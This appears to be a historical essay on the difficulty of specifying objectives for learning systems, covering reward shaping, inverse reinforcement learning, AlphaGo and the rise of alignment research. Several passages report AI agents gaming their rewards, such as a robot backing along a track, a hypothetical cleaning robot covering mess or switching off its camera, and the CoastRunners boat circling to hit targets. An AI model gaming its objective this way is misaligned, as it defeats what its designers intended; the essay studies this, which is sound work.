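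Many learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action and correct those estimates with experience. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, later showed that setting the initial estimates according to the potential leads to exactly the same corrections as adding the bonuses. This kind of shaping therefore interferes little with the task, because the potential acts as a first guess about which states are good, which the algorithm can correct with experience.

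*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with potential-based rewards on a humanoid robot, and reported that robotics had mostly continued to use ordinary shaping. Potential-based rewards made the robot learn only slightly faster, though they were easier to tune because the results depended less on how large each reward term was. Engineers who mainly wanted a robot to learn faster had little reason to switch.

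### Cases outside the theorem

The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus won't change the best policy for the original reward, but not that the original reward was the right one. If the shortest way to the bicycle's goal crosses a flower bed and the reward has no penalty for riding over flowers, the best policy is to ride through them, with or without shaping.

This limit matters for two of the four main cases. As far as the published description goes, the Lego robot's reward for staying on the track was its objective, not a bonus added to a better one, and backing up along a straight section satisfied it. Adding a potential would have left this policy as good as it was before. Sims's falling creatures also did well on the main score, and a creature that drew energy from a physics bug would have scored well under almost any reward for speed. In these cases, someone had to notice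 the behaviour and decide it wasn't what they wanted.

Ng and colleagues call the faults they explain "bugs" in shaping procedures. That description fits the bicycle, where everyone could agree on the original objective and the mistake was in the extra reward that Randløv and Alstrøm had added. It fits the Lego robot less well, because the mistake was in the stated objective itself.

### The "Curse of Goal Specification"

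By 2013 there was enough work on robots that learn by trial and error for a long survey. Kober, Bagnell and Peters, in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, concentrate on physical robots and describe four main difficulties, each of which they call a curse:

- *Dimensionality.* A robot that keeps a ball bouncing on a racket needs 20 numbers to describe its state and 7 to describe its action. If each of the 20 had only ten possible levels, there would be 10²⁰ states to explore.
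- *Real-world samples.* Robots are expensive, wear out and need people to reset them after failures.
- *Under-modelling.* Simulators could replace real trials, but small errors in them add up, and what a robot learns in simulation may not work on the hardware.
- *Goal specification.* A good reward function is surprisingly hard to define.

They call the last of these "often underestimated". Their first concern is rewards that come too rarely to learn from. A table tennis robot rewarded only for winning a match might never win one in its working life. The designer also has to balance different aims, since hitting the ball very hard may win points but can damage the robot.

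Kober and colleagues then warn that reinforcement learning algorithms are "notorious for exploiting the reward function" in unexpected ways. In their racket example, if part of the reward depends on the distance between the ball and the highest point it should reach, many solutions would lift the racket and keep the ball resting on it. They present this as a hypothetical, not as something they had observed.

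Holding the ball up on the racket could score better than bouncing it. Suppose the ball should rise 50 cm above the racket's starting height, and the robot loses points in proportion to the ball's average distance from that target. A ball in free flight slows down near the top and spends much of its time there, so its average distance from the peak is a third of the full height, or about 17 cm. A robot that lifts the racket by 40 cm and holds the ball there keeps the distance at 10 cm, which scores better than bouncing. If the arm can lift the racket by only 30 cm, the distance is 20 cm and bouncing scores higher.

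In the first situation, holding the ball is specification gaming. In the second, the robot has failed to find the better policy, like the block-lifting arm that stops beside its cube. Kober and colleagues describe these solutions as locally optimal, meaning that small changes would not improve them, which fits both situations. The raised racket looks the same either way, but a better optimiser would fix only the second.

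The survey also describes engineers deliberately replacing the reward they wanted with one a robot could learn from. In the game of ball-in-a-cup, the natural reward is 1 if the ball lands in the cup and 0 if it doesn't. To make learning feasible, engineers instead used the distance between ball and cup, with extra information about direction. Kober and colleagues consider this reward less intuitive but necessary. Stronger optimisation can therefore remove some exploits by letting the designer return to the simple reward.

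### Faults to patch

These cases contradict the strongest version of Dragan's account, in which robots were too incompetent for anyone to see a problem with objectives. The bicycle agent fell hundreds of times before it learned to balance, yet it still found the flaw in its reward. As in the block-lifting example, the agent made many attempts and the flaw was easy to find.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that someone working with a real arm or humanoid could easily go years without seeing an exploit. Sims's creatures and the bicycle were simulated, and the soccer player probably was too. In a simulator, 500 falls or 24,000 creatures took only computing time. Someone with a physical robot could make far fewer attempts and would have spent much of the day on repairs. Dragan's early work was on planning for physical arms, where she would have met few of the conditions that produced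 these cases.

The people who noticed exploits mostly treated them as faults to patch. Sims changed the starting position, and Randløv and Alstrøm mention the circling as part of their first experiments, before reporting a bicycle that reached its goal. Patching was reasonable at the time because anyone who watched a circling bicycle or a vibrating soccer player for a minute could see that something was wrong, the cause was usually easy to guess, and a simulated mistake harmed nobody. It becomes a poor strategy when exploits are hard to recognise or when the first one does serious damage.

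Some of these researchers saw a more general problem. Sims expected evolving creatures to find any bug that gave them energy. Ng and colleagues replaced individual repairs with a rule for a whole class of bonuses, although the rule takes the original reward as given. Kober and colleagues went furthest by listing goal specification alongside the basic obstacles of the field. But only two sentences of their discussion of goal specification deal with exploitation, and most of the rest concerns rewards that make learning feasible. None of these researchers argued that a more capable robot would make a wrong objective more dangerous.

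It is hard to tell how common exploits were. The known cases come from a few papers, a private conversation and a list compiled later, and such a list is more likely to include odd behaviour than a dull flaw that was quickly fixed. Robot learning researchers also had little reason to report rewards they had tried and discarded. The true number may be far higher than the published cases suggest, particularly in simulation.

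Roboticists could have known about the problem before AlphaGo. Bagnell, who co-wrote the survey, worked at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and had also co-written the paper on Crusher's cost functions. The survey also discusses inferring the reward function from expert demonstrations instead of writing it by hand, a more ambitious remedy than patching. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, had by then worked on outdoor vehicles, robot arms and four-legged robots.

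## Learning the reward from experts, 1998 to 2014

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, on the assumption that the person is pursuing that reward. A robot can then optimise the inferred reward in situations the person never demonstrated. Researchers turned to this method because they found rewards hard to write. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that "even the reward function is frequently difficult to specify manually". Their example is highway driving, where a driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither was confident that he could write down the right weights. Silver and colleagues similarly say that people drive well over rough ground, but "they are not good at articulating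 their preferences in doing so".

A robot could instead copy the expert's actions directly. ALVINN, a driving system from 1989, used a neural network to predict the steering angle from an image of the road ahead. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call this approach myopic, because the network has to predict each action without planning ahead, and small errors can add up to a route that never reaches its destination. With a reward function, a planner can look ahead. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that another robot can also reuse the reward in slightly different surroundings.

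### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

The idea began in control theory. In 1964 Kalman posed the problem of inverse optimal control, which is to find the cost function that makes an observed controller the best one. He solved it for linear systems with a single input. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Boyd and colleagues extended the solution in 1994 to linear systems with quadratic costs in general.

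The single joint with cost q·x² + r·u² shows how this works. Suppose a command u moves the joint by exactly u, and the observed controller always removes a fraction k of the error x. For this joint, the controller is optimal if

q/r = k²/(1 − k)

A controller that halves the error at each step has k = 0.5, so q/r is 0.5. A controller that removes 80% of the error at each step has a q/r of 3.2, so it puts over six times as much weight on error relative to effort. An observer can infer only the ratio from the commands, because q = 1 and r = 2 produce the same commands as q = 100 and r = 200.

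In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer a reward function from observed behavior. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for it. Ng and Russell had just worked on the shaping theorem and were now asking where the original reward could come from.

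### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose a robot watches someone move between three rooms in a row, A, B and C. Wherever the person starts, they walk to C and stay there. The robot looks for a reward for each time step spent in each room that would make this behaviour the best, given a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward in A, B and C | Total for walking from A to C and staying | Total for staying in A |
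|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 0, −5, 1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 70 | 70 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rewards fit. In the last two rows every behaviour earns the same total, so every behaviour is optimal, including walking to C. The second row fits because the person might strongly dislike B but have no other way to reach C.

The first two rewards lead to different behaviour once the building changes. Suppose someone opens a route from A to C that avoids B but takes one extra step. That route is worth about 7.3 under either reward. A robot with the first reward still walks through B, while a robot with the second takes the new route. If a baby sleeps in B, the difference matters, and the walks the robot watched contain no evidence for one reward over the other.

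The shaping theorem adds many more candidates, because adding a potential-based bonus to a reward that fits produces another reward that fits.

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. To resolve it, they choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because its margin is zero. They also penalise large rewards, which encourages solutions that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In the example, that penalty by itself favours 0, 0, 1 over 0, −5, 1, which is a sensible guess but isn't supported by the person's behaviour.

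### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the expert's true reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each feature φ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the features, and only the expert's weights w are unknown. Because the reward is a sum, the robot can total each feature over a run first and apply the weights afterwards:

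J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π)

Here μ₁(π) is the average discounted total of the first feature under the policy π, and so on. A robot that matches the expert's feature totals earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

An approximate match is also enough. Suppose the expert's totals are 60 for the right lane and 1 for driving off the road, and the robot's are 58 and 1.5. The expert's reward then exceeds the robot's by 2w₁ − 0.5w₂. Abbeel and Ng assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the two rewards differ by at most 2, whether the expert likes or dislikes the right lane.

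Their algorithm finds such a policy by repeated guessing:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, estimate its totals and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first weights reward only staying in the right lane, and the resulting policy does so by driving into slower cars. If collisions are one of the features, the policy collides far more than the expert, so the next weights will penalise collisions. In this way the algorithm exposes exploits of each provisional reward and uses them to correct it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies tried so far and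 need not match the expert's real reward.

The result is a list of policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the expert under the true weights. The designer can test them and pick one, or the robot can choose a policy at random before each run, with odds that make the average totals match the expert's. Suppose lanes are the only features, and the expert spends 70% of the time in the right lane and 30% in the middle lane to overtake. A robot that spends 70% of its trips entirely in the right lane and 30% entirely in the middle lane has the same average totals but never overtakes. Ratliff and colleagues object that policies with matching totals "can differ wildly in the behavior they actually manifest".

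The guarantee can also demand a lot of data. Abbeel and Ng prove that a sufficient number of demonstrations is

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features, ε is the allowed shortfall in reward and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.99, a shortfall of 10 where totals can reach 100, and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. But the formula covers the worst case. In the paper's tests on a simulated grid with hidden rewards, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance.

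### Five ways to drive

For their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng simulated a highway where the robot's car always went 56 mph, faster than all the other cars. The car could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side, which was sometimes the only way to avoid a collision. The 15 features recorded which lane or side of the road the car was in and its distance from the nearest car in that lane.

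Either Abbeel or Ng demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. "Nice" driving avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. "Nasty" driving hit as many cars as possible. The other three styles were staying in the right lane except to avoid cars, driving off the road on the right except to hit cars in the right lane, and staying in the middle lane regardless of traffic. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style and picked a policy by inspection.

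| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, robot | Time in right lane, demonstrator | Time in right lane, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the robot had picked up the style in every case. They could not score it against the true reward because nobody had written one. The weights mostly made sense too, with a penalty for collisions in the nice style and a large bonus for them in the nasty one. The robot learned to ram cars about as faithfully as it learned to avoid them, so with this method a robot's objective can be only as good as the demonstrator's.

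### A probability for every path

Real experts are inconsistent. A driver who takes one route on Monday and a slightly longer one on Tuesday can't have taken the best route both times. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore dropped the assumption that experts are always optimal and gave every path ζ a probability:

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

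R(ζ) is the path's total reward, again a weighted sum of its features. Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. If three routes have rewards of −10, −11 and −13, a driver takes them about 71%, 26% and 3.5% of the time.

Many probability distributions over paths match the expert's average feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference between paths beyond what those totals require. To find the weights, their program compares the model's predicted totals with the drivers' actual totals. If drivers travel more interstate miles than predicted, it raises the weight on interstates. It keeps adjusting the weights until the totals match, so the guarantee from feature matching still applies.

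This model removes some of the ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere makes all paths equally likely, so it fits the data badly if drivers have favourite routes. The scale of the rewards matters too, since doubling the three rewards above raises the probability of the favourite route from 71% to 88%. However, a careless driver with strong preferences can now look the same as a careful driver with mild ones. Later research examined errors of this kind in human models. The model also doesn't help with room B, because if every path goes through B once, a penalty on B lowers all their rewards equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

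Earlier probabilistic models applied a similar formula to each turn instead of the whole route. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them start on the same street. A turn-by-turn model splits the first choice evenly between the two starting streets, so it gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. Fitting a turn-by-turn model to real drivers' routes could make an effect of the street layout look like a driver's preference.

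They tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its 22 features counted miles on different kinds of road and different kinds of turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. On average, the route it rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, and it matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips. The fastest route according to road speeds shared 72.4% on average and matched at least 90% on 43% of trips.

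Taxi drivers therefore seem to care about more than speed, although rough estimates of travel time could explain part of the gap. The best turn-by-turn model reached 77.7% and 51%, so most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences, and the new formula added less.

### Crusher's learned costs

These ideas had a long outdoor test on Crusher, the off-road vehicle whose engineers had spent years tuning its cost function. Ratliff and colleagues call the method LEARCH. The program plans the lowest-cost path under its current cost function and compares it with the expert's path. It then raises the cost of the kinds of terrain on its own path, lowers the cost of those on the expert's path, and plans again. The method requires the expert's path to have a lower cost than the alternatives by a margin, which is larger for paths that differ more from the expert's. This requirement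 rules out a cost function that is zero everywhere.

Each demonstration narrows the range of possible costs. In the earlier example, a driver who takes a 16 m detour on grass to avoid 10 m of bushes shows that bushes should cost more than 1.6 times as much per metre as grass. If the driver crosses 10 m of bushes to avoid a 30 m detour on grass, bushes should cost less than 3 times as much as grass.

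The costs also depend on the driver's purpose. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System* describes an early test in which researchers demonstrated "stealthy" routes and the planner learned to prefer dense vegetation.

For planning over long distances, experts drew example paths on satellite images. Silver and colleagues report that this took 12 minutes at one site, compared with an hour to classify the terrain and tune its costs by hand. Routes planned with the learned map were also closer to a separate set of expert paths than those planned with the hand-tuned map. Crusher drove more than 600 km in monitored tests with learned maps.

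For the onboard sensors, a safety operator drove Crusher by remote control for about 3 km, which took a few hours of people's time. Silver and colleagues then compared three learned cost functions with the hand-tuned one over more than 150 km of driving. The best learned one was slightly faster, at 3.39 m/s against 3.24 m/s, with no significant difference in safety stops.

Another learned version had twice as many safety stops as the hand-tuned one. Silver and colleagues had trained it with Crusher's long-range planner, which ignores limits on how the vehicle can turn, but a short-range planner that respects those limits chose the vehicle's movements. Costs high enough to steer the long-range planner around an obstacle were too low for the short-range one. The learned costs therefore only made a particular planner copy the driver, and did not measure how much the driver minded hitting a rock.

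The demonstrations also had faults. A driver might head into a dead end they couldn't yet see and then turn back, and a program that assumes the whole drive was planned will treat the detour as a preference. Drivers also took needlessly wide turns. On uniform grass, no positive cost per metre gives a 12 m path a lower total cost than a 10 m one, so the program keeps lowering the cost of grass and spoils what it has learned from other drives. Silver and colleagues corrected for this by balancing the increases and decreases in cost. They also discarded moments that didn't fit the rest of the same drive. In one test, after they removed about 10% of a drive, the program predicted new drives slightly better.

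### Expert performance and intent

These methods brought robots closer to human intent than a hand-written formula did, because the trade-offs came from a person's behavior. But the designer still chose which features could be traded off. Suppose someone had demonstrated line-following to Vamplew's Lego robot, and the only feature was whether the robot was on the track. The robot would have matched the demonstrator's total exactly by backing up along a straight section. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm corrects an exploit only if some feature measures it. They acknowledge that their method depends on the features and leave constructing them automatically to future work.

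Crusher's filter had the same weakness. If a driver swerved around a bird's nest that the sensors couldn't detect, the swerve wouldn't fit any cost function, and the program might discard it even though it was good evidence of what the driver wanted. Silver and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and suggested that an engineer examine the discarded moments, because some might point to a missing feature.

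The robot also had no way to ask about the nest. It fitted a reward or a policy to a set of demonstrations and acted on the result as if it were correct. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir showed how to represent uncertainty about what an expert wanted as a probability distribution over possible rewards. Researchers used this distribution to estimate rewards and learn policies. In later, cooperative versions, the robot treats its uncertainty as a reason to consult the person.

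Abbeel and Ng worried that the difficulty of writing rewards would limit the use of reinforcement learning. None of this work was a response to powerful optimisers exploiting bad objectives, but Silver and colleagues did connect the difficulty of writing rewards to progress in robotics. Early outdoor robots only had to tell obstacles from open ground, but a vehicle that can cross ditches and flatten bushes has to decide when doing so is worthwhile. They expected cost functions to become both harder to write and more important as robots took on more complex preferences. This supports Dragan's view that better robots expose the difficulty of specifying objectives, although in 2010 the improvements that exposed it were in wheels, suspension and sensors as well as planning.

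## AlphaGo and the turn of attention to objectives, 2013 to 2018

Dragan cites AlphaGo when she explains why she began to worry about objectives. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its objective, to win the game, was one of the clearest a machine can have. Dragan took AlphaGo as a sign of how strong optimisation was becoming, and wondered what would happen when the objective was less clear.

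### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. With about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences. No computer can search them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo managed with a tiny fraction of them. (This Silver is not the one who worked on Crusher.)

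The first component was a *policy network*, a neural network that takes a board position and assigns a probability to each legal move. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

Predicting experts is only a proxy for winning, so the next stage was self-play. A copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward of 0 for every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The training program then adjusted the network's weights ρ according to

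Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where z is the final result and p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to its move a in position s. After a win, every move the network made becomes slightly more likely in similar positions, and after a loss slightly less likely. Won games include bad moves too, but over many games the good moves appear more often in wins. The self-play network beat the network that only imitated people in more than 80% of games.

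A *value network* estimated which player would win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game. They then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

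During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a *tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations. At each position in a simulation, it followed the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) ∝ P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.4 and nine tries, and another has a probability of 0.1 and none. Their bonuses are in the ratio 0.04 to 0.10, so the search will probably try the untried move next, but will return to it often only if the results are good.

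When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that a simpler policy played to the end. After the simulations, it played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained to imitate human moves than with the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. They judged each component by how much it helped AlphaGo win, so they kept the weaker network for the search.

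A computer can determine exactly who has won a game of Go, and there are no draws because White receives 7.5 extra points for moving second. AlphaGo's value network could misjudge a position, but if AlphaGo then lost the game, the final count would still record a loss. The block-lifting robot with the faulty height sensor had no such check, because its reward was the false reading.

### Matches against programs and people

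AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, running on a single machine for most of them. When it gave its opponents four free moves at the start, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A larger version with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips beat the single-machine version 77% of the time.

In October 2015 the larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap before, and many experts had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

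AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, calls Lee the top player of the past decade. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth after 280 moves. More than 60 million people in China watched the first game. Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers, told the writer Nina Haikara that the overwhelming feeling after that game was shock, because nobody had expected the program to improve so much since October.

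### Winning by a small margin

AlphaGo's objective matched the rules of Go, but AlphaGo still played moves that surprised people. A win by half a point and a win by 50 points both earned +1, so AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin.

Suppose one move wins 80% of the time by 30.5 points, another wins 90% of the time by 1.5 points, and both otherwise lose by 5.5 points. The average margin is 23.3 points for the first move and 0.8 points for the second. AlphaGo's average reward is 0.6 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so it should play the second. A human player who uses territory as a rough guide to who is ahead may find that move timid.

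In *Challenge Match*, Fan describes a possible case from the fifth game, where AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that let a group of its own stones die. He writes that this was foolish to a human looking for the best move, but AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. The dead stones also enabled another attack that would have failed earlier, and by move 68 the estimate was above 70%. But Fan thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game at move 58, so the exchange could have been a mistake that happened to do little harm.

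AlphaGo played much worse when it was losing. After Lee played a brilliant move in the fourth game, AlphaGo replied with an error and then made several moves that experts found senseless. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) points to moves 87 and 161, which were threats that Lee could easily answer. Such moves lose points or reduce later opportunities. Losing points did not matter under AlphaGo's objective, because a loss by 20 points earned the same −1 as a loss by 2. A different objective would have discouraged this. Giving up opportunities did lower AlphaGo's chance of a comeback, and a better search would have avoided it.

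None of this was specification gaming, because DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and it usually did. Someone who wanted a teaching partner, or a program that loses gracefully, would have needed a different objective. The later Go program KataGo includes the score in its objective as well as the chance of winning.

*A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go* (Chew, 2018) describes a version of the system written in the programming language Go and based on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the program learned to pass forever if passing was an allowed move. The list gives no cause. The program may have found that passing could be rewarded. If both sides pass on an empty board, for example, White wins by its 7.5 extra points. Or the program may have learned badly. In either case, "win the game"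 is an exact objective only if the software has the right rules for ending and scoring a game.

### Dragan's reaction

In her 2024 talk, Dragan remembers being in the AI lab at Berkeley, where she had recently started her research group, and watching AlphaGo beat Lee. She calls it "a little bit of a holy crap moment". She saw that optimisation was improving and would probably keep improving, though she could not tell exactly how. Anyone can define a winning board in Go, but she began to worry about how to direct the same power towards real-world goals, because nobody has written down what winning means there.

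Her examples come from robots and cars. She spent one day a week for six years at Waymo, the self-driving car company, where engineers had to define passenger comfort and driving that doesn't frighten people. They also had to decide when a car may cross a double line, which is illegal in California but sometimes sensible. In another example, a person tells a robot to clean up a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. "Clean up" is a good instruction to another person, but a robot might clear away the cards.

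Robots themselves had improved little, as Dragan admits. In her first year at Berkeley, a magazine cover showed her with a robot that seemed to be pouring her coffee. It could not pour coffee, and someone out of view was pouring liquid nitrogen while a colleague blew air.

Dragan's robots were still failing when she changed her mind, which complicates the idea that failure hid the problem until robots became competent. AlphaGo, a program without a body, had changed what she expected future machines to be able to do. She also had to believe already that real objectives are hard to write. She could not have learned that from AlphaGo, and she probably learned it from her earlier research on robots that infer what people want.

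Dragan dates the scene to 2015, but it must have taken place in spring 2016. AlphaGo played Lee that March, and DeepMind kept its 2015 match against Fan Hui secret until January 2016. The date matters because she also says in the talk that she started working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, in 2015, "right off of Superintelligence". If both statements are roughly right, she was already working on alignment when AlphaGo beat Lee.

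### Events before and after the match

Many things happened within a few years of AlphaGo's victory, and several of them could have turned researchers towards objectives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns about giving machines the wrong purpose |
| 2013–2015 | DeepMind's agents learn to play dozens of Atari video games |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
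| January 2015 | Elon Musk gives the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial |
| 2015 | Dragan starts work on alignment, by her own account |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui |
| December 2015 | A group of researchers and investors announces OpenAI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears |
| August 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley |
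| December 2016 | OpenAI describes a boat-racing agent that doesn't finish the race |

Wiener had warned more than fifty years earlier that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Because the idea was not new, it does not by itself explain why researchers turned their attention to objectives around 2016.

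Progress in deep learning may be one reason attention turned to objectives, and AlphaGo was only part of that progress. The Atari agents learned from the screen and the game's score. *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports that by 2015 one reinforcement learner could play 60 Atari games, most of them extremely well, but could not score a point in one that people find simple. These agents arguably raised the question of objectives more directly than AlphaGo did, because a video game's score is often a proxy for something else, such as finishing a race, while winning is the whole point of Go.

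Google reportedly paid over $500 million for DeepMind two years before Lee's match, according to a University of Alberta timeline. The purchase is evidence that well-informed people expected learning machines to become powerful, but not that they worried about the machines' objectives.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be disastrous if it pursued a badly chosen goal, and the book helped popularise the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Brian Christian, whose book on alignment draws on interviews with researchers, told Wiblin that Bostrom was "pulling the fire alarm" about long-term risks. Christian began working on his book full-time in 2016, when he saw thought experiments from 2013 and 2014 turning into problems with real systems. Dragan also mentions Bostrom's book and the paperclip example when she explains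 how she started.

Some of the funding for research on AI risk also came before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Musk made his gift to the Future of Life Institute more than a year before the match, a few months after he had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell with Dragan among its senior researchers, opened five months after the match, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. AlphaGo could have had some influence on the center, but Russell had been asking how to recover people's rewards since 1998, and a research center usually takes months to plan and fund.

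Dragan gave an interview in January 2017 to the Future of Life Institute, which had just held a conference on beneficial AI. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), she says that even AI experts find it hard to specify what a machine should maximise, and that the results of trying are sometimes surprising, "and not in a good way". She draws on robotics, where researchers had defined how a robot should move without accounting for people, and had assumed that people could give robots perfect demonstrations. She adds that because AI is becoming more capable, it is time to think about how people will use it.

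Dragan does not mention AlphaGo in that interview, but this proves little because the questions were about the conference and its principles. The interview does show that, ten months after the match, she could explain the whole problem through her own field.

The match gave people a specific date by which an expert forecast had failed, which a book or a grant could not easily have done. If a feat that seemed ten years away has already happened, other forecasts may be too slow as well, and problems that seemed distant become more urgent. Irpan (2016) did not draw that conclusion, writing after the first game that the win was amazing and historic but gave no reason to expect human-level general AI within a few years.

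AlphaGo probably made an existing concern more urgent for Dragan. The evidence that it was the main cause is weaker for other researchers, because the funding and the arguments predated the match. Nobody can test what would have happened without the match, and people remember a dramatic event more easily than a gradual change in what their colleagues discuss.

### A cleaning robot with five problems

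*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, helped to turn these concerns into research. It uses an imaginary cleaning robot to introduce five problems:

- *Negative side effects.* The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- *Reward hacking.* If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess or switch off its camera.
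- *Scalable oversight.* People can't check every decision, such as whether an object on the floor is rubbish or somebody's phone.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot should try different ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight becomes a problem when the designer can judge what the robot should do but lacks the resources to do so often. The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is right.

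Christian credits the paper with turning abstract worries about AI into ordinary machine learning problems that researchers could start on immediately. It appeared three months after Lee's match, and its introduction mentions Go as one example of recent progress, alongside computer vision, video games and autonomous vehicles. That fits deep learning in general better than a single match as the explanation for the turn of attention to objectives.

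Amodei and colleagues used a cleaning robot as their example in 2016, before any robot could clean a house well enough to face most of the problems they listed. Roboticists in earlier decades had usually waited for a robot to misbehave and then corrected the cost function.

### The boat that kept circling

Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Amodei, described a real example, though from a video game rather than a robot. An agent had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark.

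The agent found a lagoon where its boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20% higher than human players did on average. Because its score was also higher than a boat could earn by completing the course normally, more training would not have sent it to the finish line.

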